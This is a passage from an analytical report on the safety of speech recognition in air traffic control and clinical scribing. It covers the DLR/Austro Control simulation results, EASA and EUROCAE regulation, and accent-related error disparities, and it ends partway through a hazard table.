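DLR and the Austrian provider Austro Control tested the last three uses at DLR's simulator in Braunschweig from September to November 2022. Twelve Austrian controllers guided simulated arrivals to one runway at Vienna. Each worked four 35-minute runs, two with speech recognition and two in which they entered every command with a mouse. Half the runs had 30 arrivals an hour and half had 42. There were no departures or aircraft passing through.

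The aim was to recognise over 97% of callsigns with fewer than 1% wrong. The software recognised 97.8% and got 0.6% wrong. Of the commands that belong in the radar label, it got 92.5% right and 2.4% wrong, and produced nothing for the rest.

In the runs without speech recognition, controllers spent 12,700 seconds entering commands, about a quarter of the total. In the runs with it, they spent 405 seconds.

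The labels were also more accurate:

| | Mouse only | With speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Commands for the label | 6,320 | 6,400 |
| Wrong or missing in the label | 617 | 219 |
| Share | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Average per hour of traffic | 44 | 16 |

(The paper prints 11.6% for the mouse-only runs, but its own counts give 9.8%.)

This is the best evidence in the assessment, because the same controllers did the same kind of work with the recogniser and by hand. It also shows how poorly busy controllers maintain the labels by hand, so a recogniser that makes errors can still be an improvement if the existing procedure leads to more of them.

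The controllers, however, fixed only a little over half of the labels that needed attention. An error or omission affected 7.5% of the 6,400 commands, or 480 labels, and 219 of these were still incorrect afterwards.

In questionnaires, the controllers judged the risk of forgetting something important to be lower with speech recognition, and they had more confidence in the system. On two of the ten safety questions, the average answer was slightly worse with speech recognition, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

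### Whether to miss a callsign or risk a wrong one

A recogniser's developers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how confident the software must be before it shows a result. The two simulations sit at different points on this scale. Per 1,000 transmissions, the targets allow:

| Target | Not recognised | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 150 to 500 | About 0 |
| Vienna | About 20 | Up to 10 |

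Which is safer depends on how much worse a wrong callsign is than a missing one. If it is *w* times as bad, the Vienna target does as much harm as the Madrid target when

$$20 + 10w = 150 \quad\text{or}\quad 20 + 10w = 500$$

The Vienna target is safer if a wrong callsign is less than 13 times as bad as a missing one, and the Madrid target is safer if it is more than 48 times as bad. Between those values, which is safer depends on how many callsigns the Madrid software actually misses.

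If no highlight appears when a pilot calls, the controller spends a few seconds searching, but a wrong highlight could lead the controller to instruct the wrong aircraft. A wrong highlight could easily be 50 times as bad as a missing one, particularly when two similar callsigns are on the frequency, so the cautious Madrid setting looks safer for this use.

The Vienna setting makes more sense when the controller is the one calling. They already know which aircraft they mean, so a wrong highlight is unlikely to mislead them, but without a highlight they lose a check on whether they are about to change the right label.

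For labels, the safer choice is less clear. Frequent gaps would force controllers back to the mouse, and in the mouse-only runs they left many labels wrong or incomplete. But a wrong level is easier to overlook than a gap, and the system accepts it after ten seconds. The Vienna setting is safer if controllers or another system checks the values. Developers could also set a separate threshold for each kind of command, requiring more confidence for an altitude than for a radio frequency.

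The Madrid controllers wanted more highlights, but the software they had used made no identification errors, so they had not yet experienced a wrong highlight in heavy traffic. One compromise, suggested in the hazard table, is to show doubtful callsigns in a different colour.

Only Madrid tested the highlighting of pilots' calls. The Vienna error rate of 0.6% is for controllers' speech. Pilots' speech is harder to recognise, so a similar setting would probably produce more errors with it.

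### Does the risk really stay the same?

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude that speech recognition is ready for industrialisation, meaning manufacturers can start turning the prototypes into products. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports DLR's public claim, in *Safe use of automatic radiotelephony understanding in air traffic control* (2023), that the technology poses no additional safety risks at the controller's workstation.

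Much of the safety argument depends on the severity rating. In Vienna, the software got about 150 label commands wrong in 14 hours of traffic. Assuming each arrival spent 20 minutes with the controller, that traffic amounted to about 170 flight hours, so there was nearly one wrong command per flight hour. If the workshop had rated hazard 7 one class more severe, the limit would have been one per thousand flight hours, and the prototype's error rate would have been about 900 times the limit.

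The workshop was probably right that most wrong labels have no effect on safety. Controllers working by hand left 44 labels an hour wrong or incomplete, and these clearly do not cause 44 incidents an hour. But a few could matter a lot, such as a wrong level just before the controller clears another aircraft through that level. The team gave every wrong command the same rating, which hides these cases. It could have rated a wrong altitude separately from a wrong speed.

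The comparison of labels has a similar weakness, because it counts wrong and missing values together. The paper describes the improvement as a reduction in missing input, so speech recognition may have removed hundreds of gaps while adding some wrong values, which are harder to see. A breakdown of the 219 remaining errors would show whether this happened.

The claim that the prototypes met the requirements is also too strong:

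| Requirement for controllers' speech | Madrid simulation | Vienna simulation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 85% of commands recognised | 60% with the callsign and all details correct | 92.5% |
| Fewer than 2.5% wrong | Not given | 2.4% for label commands, 2.8% for all commands |

The Madrid prototype meets the first requirement only if getting a command's type alone right counts as recognising the command. The Vienna prototype meets the second only for commands that appear in the label, and by so little that another set of recordings could easily have put it over the limit. The paper gives no results for the requirements on pilots' commands.

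The fourteen controllers each used the software for a few hours at most, so the simulations cannot show whether people check the labels less carefully after a year of mostly correct ones. The 14 hours of simulated arrivals also could not reveal a rare accident. The paper acknowledges these limits and warns that the results may not transfer to other control rooms. It adds that the team assessed noise, accents and radio interference only as they happened to occur in the tests, and it leaves cybersecurity to each site.

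The assessment treated the recogniser as a component with a measured error rate and did not examine whether the AI was trustworthy. A full examination would also cover whether the training recordings represent the people who will use the system, how the recogniser handles speech unlike those recordings, and how anyone would notice if its performance declined. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues say the assessment must continue with data from live operation.

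On SESAR's nine-point scale of technical maturity, the software had reached level 6, a demonstration in a realistic environment. SESAR JU's *D4.1.120-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR TRL6 Contextual Note* accordingly leaves further work for the industrialisation phase or for deployment. (SESAR JU is the partnship that runs the programme.)

### The rules in late 2026

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires providers of air traffic services to assess a new system and show that safety in their particular environment will be no worse after the change than before. Unlike the British test for medical scribes, this duty does not depend on what the manufacturer says its product is for. A provider that bought one of the SESAR prototypes as a finished product would still need its own assessment, with its own traffic, radios and monitoring aids.

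The regulation was not written for machine learning. Engineers normally assure aviation software by breaking its intended behaviour down into written requirements and checking the program against each one. Nobody can write requirements for how a neural network should handle every possible sound, and much of its behaviour comes from its training data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing guidance for this since before the SESAR simulations ended. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels:

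| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Automates information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Cooperates with a person, and can take automatic actions under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues place speech recognition at level 2. A label whose value is accepted automatically after ten seconds fits level 2 well, though a highlight that disappears by itself might belong at level 1.

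EASA wants evidence about the training data, testing under abnormal conditions, a workable role for the human and monitoring after deployment. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The Vienna results illustrate this, since controllers in that role left nearly half of the faulty labels uncorrected.

None of this is yet a binding set of rules for AI in air traffic control. EASA published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and the latest version of its guidance, still marked as proposed, on 3 June 2026. The regulatory proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with general specifications for trustworthy AI. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.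 EASA lists Regulation 2017/373 among the laws it intends to amend, along with the rules for controllers' licences and ground equipment.

Manufacturers are waiting for a technical standard as well. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Their standard for systems that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, should give manufacturers and regulators an agreed way to show that such a system is fit for use.

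The machine-learning standard has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. A company developing a speech recogniser for controllers today is therefore subject to a law that requires a safety assessment, but has no finished standard to follow for the machine-learning part.

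In the United States, the government has said that AI will support controllers and leave the decisions to them. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reported in September that Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, whose department includes the FAA, had promised "a slow roll into the airspace". Duffy expects AI to supply information, such as routes around bad weather. This policy does not specify what evidence a supplier would need to get a speech recogniser approved. It also leaves the status of label filling unclear, because the software supplies information and makes no decision about traffic, but a controller may base the next decision on what it wrote.

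### What controllers actually use

Suppliers now offer most of the functions that SESAR tested, but evidence that controllers use them with live traffic is hard to find. In an advertisement, the German electronics company Rohde & Schwarz offers a product that highlights callsigns, fills in labels and detects readback errors, but names no control room that has installed it. In Airport Industry-News' *How integrated voice will transform ATC*, the supplier Frequentis describes tests of similar functions with DLR.

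The most specific plan is for Frankfurt airport. In 2024 DLR licensed its speech recognition technology to EML, a company in Heidelberg. SESAR JU named Frankfurt's apron controllers, who direct aircraft around the parking areas, as the first planned users. It said the product "soon may become operational" but gave no date. Aircraft on an apron move slowly, so a wrong entry there is less likely to be catastrophic than a wrong altitude for an aircraft in flight, but it could still contribute to a collision.

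Training simulators, by contrast, already use speech recognition to play the pilots, and a misrecognised command there wastes part of a lesson but endangers nobody. Halldale's *AI Voice Technology Enhances Air Traffic Simulation* describes a new version of one such product, made by UFA, which can also make deliberate readback errors for the trainee to catch. UFA's chief executive puts its accuracy at over 98% in real training facilities, but that figure does not carry over to live traffic, where real pilots speak over noisy radios.

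Some AI tools for air traffic control do not involve speech recognition. In June 2026 the FAA gave the company Air Space Intelligence a contract for software at its Command Center, which plans traffic flows across the country. News reports that controllers are getting AI may be about tools of this kind.

Other products transcribe radio calls for people who are not directing traffic at that moment. On 1 December 2026, Midwest ATC, which runs more than 100 air traffic control facilities in the United States and abroad, announced that it would adopt an AI model from Archer Aviation. Staff will be able to search transcripts of radio calls alongside surveillance data when they investigate incidents, review controllers' work or prepare training. Neither company has given a date, according to *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* (Ryan, 2026).

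A transcription error is less urgent here because an investigator can go back to the recording, but it could still mislead someone who relies on the search. If the software wrote "one one zero" for "one two zero", a search for instructions to descend to flight level 120 would miss that call.

Archer is also working with Jeppesen ForeFlight to put live transcripts of air traffic control into an app for pilots, partly to help private pilots spot readback errors. If the transcript differs from what a pilot remembers, the pilot can ask the controller to repeat the instruction. The danger is that a pilot who heard correctly will trust a wrong transcript instead.

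## Error rates for accented and non-native speakers

Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others, and an average error rate does not show this difference. Many doctors and patients have accents that are rare in the software's training recordings, and an air traffic controller may hear pilots from a dozen countries in one shift. The difference is hard to measure because groups of speakers often also differ in their microphones, background noise and the words they use.

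### Accent, dialect and non-native speech

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, and everyone has one, as Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessment and analysis of accents in air traffic control speech*. A non-native speaker is someone who learned the language after learning another. A recogniser may badly handle the accent of a doctor from Lagos who has spoken English since childhood, yet have no trouble with a Dutch controller who learned English at school. A dialect differs from the standard language in grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation.

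Non-native speakers can be harder to transcribe for reasons besides accent. They may hesitate while looking for a word, or use one from their first language. According to *Beyond WER* (2026), language learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, and Whisper transcribes only 56% of disfluent words correctly.

The International Civil Aviation Organization requires pilots and controllers to reach at least level four on its scale of English proficiency. This is meant to ensure that people can understand each other on the radio, but speech recognition software may still misrecognize speakers who meet the requirement.

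### Why the errors increase

A neural network learns which sounds go with which words from its training recordings, so it does worse with pronunciations that are rare in those recordings. Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) note in *AfriSpeech-200* that Common Voice, a large public collection of speech, contains less than ten hours of African English. They found that recognisers transcribed "Lauren" and "Bryan" very well but failed badly on "Ogochukwu", an Igbo name, and "Uwimana", a Rwandan one.

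Collections of air traffic control speech also have gaps in the accents they cover. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 collections. Most of those with a stated accent are European or American, one includes Mandarin, and none is described as Southeast Asian.

Recognisers have more trouble with accented speech when it contains drug names or place names. A recogniser can often guess an ordinary word from the words around it, even if the sound is unfamiliar. Those words help much less with "digoxin" or the name of a local waypoint, so the recogniser depends more on the sound. *Performant ASR Models for Medical Entities in Accented Speech* (Afonja, Olatunji and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which "digoxin" was transcribed as "dikod sin" and "spironolactone" as "spiro no lactone".

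Switching between languages causes other errors. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), in which developers describe their own telephone assistant for patients, gives the example of software that transcribes the Spanish "sí" (yes) as the letter C or the English word "see". The record could then lack the patient's confirmation. The developers also say that general-purpose Arabic recognisers often have word error rates above 30% on medicine names.

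### Black and white speakers in the United States

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The recognisers got at least half the words wrong in 23% of the clips from Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

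To find out why, the researchers compared 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said the same words. Error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers on most of the services. Microsoft's service, the most accurate, had error rates of 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. Differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain the gap, so the cause was probably pronunciation and rhythm.

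The two groups came from different parts of the country, which could account for some of the gap. But Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used relatively few features of African American Vernacular English, had a median error rate of 20%, close to the 15% and 18% for white speakers at the two California sites. This suggests that dialect mattered more than race itself. The recordings were not medical and the recognisers are many years old, so the study is better evidence of what caused the gap than of today's error rates.

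In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar gap in health care. They recorded nurses visiting older patients at home in New York City and transcribed what the patients said. All the patients spoke English as their primary language, so this study also compared native speakers.

| Recogniser | Median word error rate, white patients | Median word error rate, Black patients |
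|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon, medical | 37% | 54% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 72% | 75% |

The difference for Whisper could easily be due to chance. The Amazon gaps are larger, but they are also based on few people. The researchers recruited 35 Black and white patients, but the 860 utterances they analysed came from only ten, five in each group. One patient with a faint voice could shift a group's median considerably.

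The team also counted negative words such as "no" and "not". Transcripts from Amazon's general recogniser had too few, mainly for Black patients, while those from its medical recogniser tended to have too many. Either error could reverse the meaning of an answer about symptoms, but the counts don't measure how often this happened. For example, some speakers of African American Vernacular English say "I don't know nothing", which means the same thing if one of the two negatives is lost.

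The results for medical names were the opposite, with more errors for white patients. But the recordings contained only 21 such names, including Tylenol and Xanax, which is too few to show much about either group. Amazon's general recogniser got 13 of the 21 wrong, and its medical recogniser got 10 wrong.

Error rates were high on short answers for all speakers. Amazon's general recogniser had an average word error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37% on those of more than eleven. Zolnoori and colleagues attribute this mainly to the software assigning words to the wrong speaker. If the software assigns a patient's "no" to the nurse, an AI scribe may treat the question as unanswered.

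### Drug names in African-accented English

The largest body of work on accented clinical speech comes from Africa, where most English-speaking countries use English as the official language of medical records. For AfriSpeech-200, Olatunji and colleagues collected 200 hours of English sentences read aloud by 2,463 people with 120 accents. About 62% of the clips were clinical, and roughly two-thirds of all clips came from Nigeria.

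Whisper's error rate on African-accented English varied widely by accent: 14% for Afrikaans speakers, 19% for Swahili, 33% for Yoruba and 42% for Fante, a language of Ghana. A single figure for the whole group would be inaccurate for most of these speakers.

Afonja and colleagues then used 2,844 of the clinical clips to test how many medicines each recogniser transcribed exactly:

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Medicines transcribed exactly |
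|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 37% | 42% |
| Microsoft Azure | 44% | 61% |
| Amazon, medical | 52% | 57% |
| Google, medical | 53% | 57% |
| Amazon, general | 54% | 21% |

Whisper-large had the lowest word error rate of these five but missed more than half of the drug names. A hospital that chose it over Azure for its better overall accuracy would have got more drug names wrong. The two Amazon products had almost the same word error rate, but the medical one recognized nearly three times as many drug names.

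Some of the misses were harmless, such as "quinidan", which a doctor would probably recognise as quinidine. The test counted these the same as writing the name of another real drug, which is far more dangerous. The percentages are also approximate, because software rather than clinicians picked out the medicines in the reference transcripts.

These results do not show how much of the difficulty comes from accent, because no American or British speakers read the same sentences. Drug names are hard for recognisers whatever the speaker's accent. Whisper-large transcribed 72% of body-part names correctly, probably because words like "heart" and "liver" are common in everyday speech.

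### Clinical tests from 2025 and 2026

Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, tested newer recognisers on several sets of African recordings. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 2.0% on LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks. Its error rate was 26.5% on AfriSpeech-200 and 31.8% on simulated conversations between doctors and patients in Nigeria. Azure, GPT-4o Transcribe and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash all had error rates between 27% and 31% on the Nigerian conversations.

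Comparing these figures with LibriSpeech exaggerates the effect of accent, because audiobooks are unusually easy to transcribe. Whisper's error rate was 13.5% on another set of African conversations, some of them medical, compared with 16.0% on AMI, a widely used set of meeting recordings. The recording and the topic can evidently matter as much as the accent.

Errors caused by the length of a recording can also be mistaken for errors caused by accent or medical vocabulary. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had a word error rate of 130% on the Nigerian consultations, probably because it struggled with their length. It did badly on both sets of long conversations but as well as Whisper on the short clips of AfriSpeech-200. Ashungafac and colleagues instead cite the 130% rate as evidence that success on clean English does not carry over to accented or medical speech.

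Intron-Sahara V2 had the lowest error rate on the Nigerian consultations, at 18.1%. On a set with many African names, numbers and spoken commands, its error rate was 11.7%, against 43.2% for Whisper. The researchers work for Intron Health, which makes the model and collected much of the test speech, so the model's training recordings may resemble the test more closely than its competitors' do. Even so, a regional company seems able to do much better than the global ones on words that matter in a patient's record.

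Consultations in India often mix languages, and *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) argues that errors in dosage quantities are the most consequential. Scribe software has only the sound, so it can't check the drug and the amount against the packet as a listener who sees it can. *MedWER* (2026) offers a free tool that scores medical words separately from other words. One of its tests has 543 recordings of accented English containing real drug names.

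A particular error may still have a cause other than the speaker's accent. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function*, a single narrator read surgical case reports to several products. Heidi's scribe changed hypothyroidism to hyperthyroidism, the opposite condition. Tortus changed a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, from 0.57 to 9.57. Amazon's medical recogniser changed "nodal metastasis" to "no metastases", which wrongly indicated that the cancer had not spread.

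Errors in an accented speaker's transcript may have causes other than the accent. Researchers could test whether accent affects the errors by having people with different accents read the same reports into the same microphone.

### Why two radio tests gave 1% and 13%

Aviation studies are even harder to interpret, because noise and local vocabulary vary so much. In *Applying Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Automatic Speech Recognition to Air Traffic Control*, a master's thesis written at Delft, van Doorn (2023) fine-tuned Whisper (trained it further) on two public collections of radio speech, ATCOSIM and ATCO2. The resulting model had a word error rate of 1.17% on ATCOSIM and 13.46% on ATCO2.

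| | ATCOSIM | ATCO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Ten controllers with German, Swiss and French accents | Pilots and controllers, mainly around Europe |
| Traffic | Simulated | Real |
| Sound | Clear, recorded at the source | Noisy, picked up by volunteers' antennas |
| Vocabulary | One simulated en-route centre | Many airports |
| Amount used | About 10 hours | About 1 hour |

Non-native speakers had the better result, so the difference between native and non-native English clearly does not explain the gap. Van Doorn attributes the gap mainly to noise. ATCO2 also includes pilots, who are harder to transcribe, and covers many airports, so it contains more local names. Its test portion was only about 14 minutes long, so its result is also less precise.

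The 1.17% error rate also understates the errors to expect with new speakers. Van Doorn split the ATCOSIM recordings at random, so the same ten voices appeared in both the training and test data. When he kept two speakers out of the training data, the error rate on those two was 3.88%. A control room that hires a new controller should expect a rate closer to 3.88%, and a higher one if the radio is noisy.

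### Asian-accented radio speech

Wee and colleagues, who work for Singapore's air force, tested Whisper on Southeast Asian-accented recordings. They compared a version fine-tuned on ATCO2 with their own version, which they trained on 37 hours of local speech.

| Version of Whisper | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM | Southeast Asian recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3, as released | 79% | 80% | 93% |
| Large-v3, fine-tuned on ATCO2 | 38% | 46% | 55% |
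| Small, fine-tuned on Southeast Asian speech | 57% | 51% | 9.8% |

The Singaporean model was by far the most accurate on Singaporean recordings but had error rates above 50% on both European collections. Each model did best on recordings like those it was trained on, so Southeast Asian speech is not inherently harder for software than European speech.

Accent probably explains only part of these differences. The recordings also differ in noise and in local words, as Wee and colleagues acknowledge. The formatting of the transcripts may matter even more. If the reference transcript has "three five zero" and the software writes "350", a simple comparison counts several errors, although both are right. In van Doorn's thesis, an untuned version of Whisper had an error rate of 79% on ATCOSIM before the transcripts were converted to the same format and 18% afterwards. Wee and colleagues report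 80% for untuned Whisper, which is so close to the 79% that formatting differences may have inflated it too.

A fine-tuned model learns the format of its training transcripts as well as the accent, so learning the accent explains only part of the drop in error rate from 55% to 9.8%. Still, 9.8% is a good result for noisy local radio speech.

*ASTRA* (2026) describes a training simulator for controllers tested with Singaporean-accented speech. The simulator's recogniser had error rates of 20% to 35% across European and Singaporean recordings. Another model, MERaLiON, did fairly well on general Singaporean speech but worse on speech from Singaporean controllers, evidently because it was not well suited to aviation language.

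Pan and colleagues tried to measure the effect of accent using recordings from approach controllers in eastern China. They scored how far the sounds in each recording departed from a standard pronunciation, then counted the errors that two recognisers made. The highest correlation between accent score and errors was 0.2637, so the accent score accounted for about 7% of the variation in errors (0.2637 squared). For Whisper, the highest correlation was 0.15, or about 2% of the variation. In their summary, Pan and colleagues report the 0.2637 correlation as a 26.37% impact on accuracy, and Wee and colleagues incorrectly repeat it as a difference in accuracy.

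Even these correlations may not reflect accent. The researchers used a program to detect unusual sounds, and radio noise can cause errors in such a program just as it does in a recogniser. They also counted total errors per recording, and longer messages tend to contain more errors of both kinds.

### How a good average hides a bad result

Suppose that 90% of a hospital's speakers have a word error rate of 5% and the other 10% have a rate of 25%. If everyone speaks about the same amount, the average is

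$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 7\%$$

A hospital that required an average error rate below 10% would accept this product, which averages 7%, even though it gets one word in four wrong for a tenth of the speakers. Those speakers account for 36% of all the errors (2.5 of the 7 percentage points).

Speech recognition software for air traffic control can also meet an average accuracy requirement while performing poorly for some controllers. The SESAR assessment required software to recognise more than 85% of controllers' commands. If it recognised 92% for nine controllers in ten and only 60% for the rest, the average would be 88.8%, and the software would pass. The controllers in the smaller group would have to enter or correct four commands in ten by hand.

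A small test may include nobody from the affected group. If 20 speakers are chosen at random, there is a 12% chance that none will come from a group that makes up a tenth of the population (0.9 to the power of 20). On average, two will, which is too few to distinguish the effect of an accent from that of an unusual voice. Testers therefore need to deliberately recruit enough people from each group and report results for each group separately. Ontario's buyers instead accepted vendors' descriptions of their bias controls, so they had no results by group.

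### What fine-tuning and context can recover

Afonja and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Whisper-medium, on both clinical and general African-accented speech. This raised the share of medicines it transcribed exactly from 34% to 73%. The model still missed more than a quarter of the medicines, so a clinician would have to check every one.

When the model was trained only on general African-accented speech, the share of medicines it transcribed correctly fell from 34% to 11%. That speech included more of the accents but few drug names, which probably made the model more likely to write ordinary words instead. A vendor's statement that it has trained its product on diverse accents is therefore not enough, because the training also has to cover the vocabulary of the job.

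Olatunji and colleagues found that fine-tuning Whisper on AfriSpeech-200 also cut its error rate by an average of 44% on 20 accents that were missing from the training recordings. For speakers of Bini, a Nigerian language, the error rate fell from 83% to 41%, which still leaves the transcript nearly useless.

However, error rates rose for Afrikaans speakers, from 14% to 21%, and for several other groups that Whisper had already handled fairly well. Whisper-medium's error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 17% to 42% after fine-tuning, though changes in formatting may explain some of this. Wee and colleagues describe a similar problem at Airbus, where training a recogniser on Chinese-accented speech made it worse at the accents it had been trained on earlier.

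A hospital or control centre with a mixed staff should therefore retest every group after fine-tuning, including those that had no problem before. Another option is to keep the main model unchanged and add a small trained component, called an adapter, for each accent. *Beyond WER* cites research in which separate adapters did better than fine-tuning one model for everybody. The product then has to identify which adapter a speaker needs, and a wrong choice could add errors.

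Training on local recordings can also reduce errors in air traffic control. Van Doorn fine-tuned Whisper on less than two and a half hours of speech from one control tower, which reduced its error rate there from 32.0% to 13.3%. The model learned the tower's noise, procedures and place names as well as its speakers' accents. This hardly matters if the aim is only to reduce errors at that tower, but it means the result does not show how much of the improvement came from learning the accents.

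Recordings of air traffic control speech need careful transcription by hand, and few towers have many of them. *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) examines whether artificial speech can supplement a small set of real recordings from Daytona Beach airport in Florida. The artificial voices would need to cover the accents of the people who use the airport.

Context data can reduce errors without further training. Van Doorn gave untuned Whisper a list of aviation terms and, for ATCO2, the nearby callsigns and waypoints. The error rate on ATCO2 fell from 29.1% to 24.0%. For the tower recordings, which came without callsign data, the general terms alone raised the rate from 32.0% to 35.1%, so the local names probably caused the improvement on ATCO2. Radar data had a similar benefit in the HAAWAII project.

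A clinic could supply the recogniser with the names of its doctors and the medicines it prescribes most often. This should help with an unfamiliar pronunciation of "spironolactone", but it also risks keyword hallucination. The telephone assistant uses several recognisers for Arabic, which vote on the name of each medicine based partly on how similar the candidates sound. Voting works best if the recognisers make different mistakes, but recognisers trained on similar recordings may all choose the same wrong drug.

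### From unequal errors to unequal harm

None of these studies linked an error caused by an accent to a patient injury or an aircraft incident. Zolnoori and colleagues warn of misdiagnoses, wrong treatment and medication errors, but they assessed transcripts, not patient outcomes. They also mention a diary study in which African American users described feelings akin to discrimination when speech recognition repeatedly failed them.

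It is still reasonable to expect more errors to cause more harm unless people catch the additional ones, and people may be less likely to notice errors with these speakers. A doctor who found a patient hard to understand will remember the conversation less well when checking the draft. A patient with limited English may also be less able to spot a mistake in the note.

Clinicians who dictate know what they meant to say, but correcting a poor recogniser's errors takes time. Olatunji and colleagues write that doctors in very busy African clinics may see more than 30 patients a day, which leaves little time for corrections.

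To measure any additional harm, researchers who track how errors in signed notes affect later care would need to compare speakers by language background. Clinics would therefore have to record this background, with the speakers' consent.

In air traffic control, uneven accuracy could also lead controllers to dismiss alerts about some pilots. Suppose a readback checker wrongly flags 3% of correct readbacks from most pilots but 20% of those from pilots with an unfamiliar accent. In 1,000 correct readbacks, of which 100 come from the second group, it would raise 27 false alarms about the first group and 20 about the second. A controller might soon learn to dismiss alerts about certain airlines. If the controller also finds those pilots harder to understand, the checker would be of little use for the readbacks where the controller most needs help.

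## Does each sector need its own safety assessment?

If a company has tested a speech recogniser thoroughly in hospitals and wants to sell it to an air traffic control provider, the provider could probably reuse most of the testing method but very few of the results.

### The argument for separate assessments

The expected harm from a recogniser is a sum over the different kinds of error it makes:

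$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_k f_k \, u_k \, s_k$$

For each kind of error *k*, *f* is how often the software makes it, *u* is the share that nobody corrects in time, and *s* is the average harm from an uncorrected error. Word error rate roughly measures the total of the *f* values and gives no information about *u* or *s*.

The argument has four premises:

1. The harm depends on which word is wrong. A lost "good morning" does nothing, but a wrong digit in an altitude or a dose could kill someone.
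2. Error rates change with vocabulary, noise and speakers. One version of Whisper got 2% of words wrong in audiobooks and 32% in simulated Nigerian consultations.
3. The time available to correct an error varies enormously. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute uses up the normal 1,000 feet of vertical separation in 40 seconds, whereas a false allergy can sit in a medical record for years before a doctor acts on it.
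4. The safeguards differ. A pilot reads an instruction back within seconds, while a clinician signs the note later, mostly from memory.

If all this is true, a good result on a general benchmark does not show that a recogniser is safe in a clinic or a control room, and a good result in one of those settings does not show that it is safe in the other.

The argument would still work if the software made the same errors everywhere, because the share that people catch would still vary. In the American studies from the 1990s, the share of wrong readbacks that controllers missed was five times as large on approach as en route. Those were pilots' errors, but how well controllers catch software errors probably also depends on how busy they are.

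Having more time to correct an error does not necessarily make it less dangerous. A wrong altitude on a controller's screen usually stops mattering once the aircraft has landed or left the sector, but an error in a medical record remains after the clinician has forgotten the visit. A year later, the patient may be the only person who could say that nobody mentioned the aspirin allergy listed in the record.

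The readback and the signature also check different things. A controller can catch a pilot's mishearing from the readback, but can catch the software's error only by comparing the readback with the screen. A clinician's signature covers the software's text, but the clinician signs after the conversation has ended.

If a recogniser had been tested only in hospitals, nobody would know whether it would be dangerous in a control room. The hospital results could still help the control room decide what to test for. The study that found Whisper invents text used interviews in which people retold fairy tales, and that was reason enough for hospitals to test for the same fault. A control room should likewise test a similar model on static and silence. But if a hospital finds no invented text in its own consultations, that is little evidence of how often the model would invent text on the radio.

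### One recogniser in two workplaces

Suppose a recogniser has a word error rate of 5% in both a clinic and a control room. This assumption favours a shared assessment, since the two rates would probably differ in practice. A 5% rate is also respectable, because people usually get 4 to 11% of words wrong when they transcribe speech, according to Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues.

The recogniser would make 75 word errors in a 1,500-word consultation, so a doctor with four such consultations an hour would get 300 errors an hour. A controller who gives 100 instructions an hour, each 11 words long, would get 55.

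Neither total shows how many errors matter. In the Vienna simulation, the recogniser had a word error rate of 3.1%. If its errors had been scattered at random, about a quarter of nine-word commands would have contained at least one:

$$1 - 0.969^9 \approx 25\%$$

The software failed on only 7.9% of commands. It got 2.8% wrong and produced nothing for the other 5.1%. Many of the word errors were probably in greetings and other words that did not affect the command. Data about nearby flights probably also helped with callsigns.

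Clinical speech can have the opposite pattern. On African-accented clinical speech, Whisper got a larger share of medicine names wrong than of words overall. The same overall error rate of 5% could therefore mean that the most important words have fewer errors than average on the radio but more in a clinic.

An assessor in the clinic might start with these hazards:

| Hazard in the clinic | Who could notice | How soon | Evidence needed |
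|---|---|---|---|
| The note has the wrong drug or dose | The clinician; a pharmacist, if the error reaches a prescription | Minutes to days | Error rates for the drugs this clinic prescribes; the share of planted errors its clinicians catch |
| The note loses a "no" or gains an allergy | The clinician; later, the patient | Minutes to years | Signed notes compared with recordings |
| The note leaves out a symptom | The clinician or patient, from memory | Minutes, or never | Facts from recordings looked up one by one in the notes |
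| The software invents a sentence during a pause | The clinician | Minutes, or never | Tests with the pauses and background sounds of real appointments |

For the control room, the list would look quite different:

| Hazard in the control room | Who could notice | How soon | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
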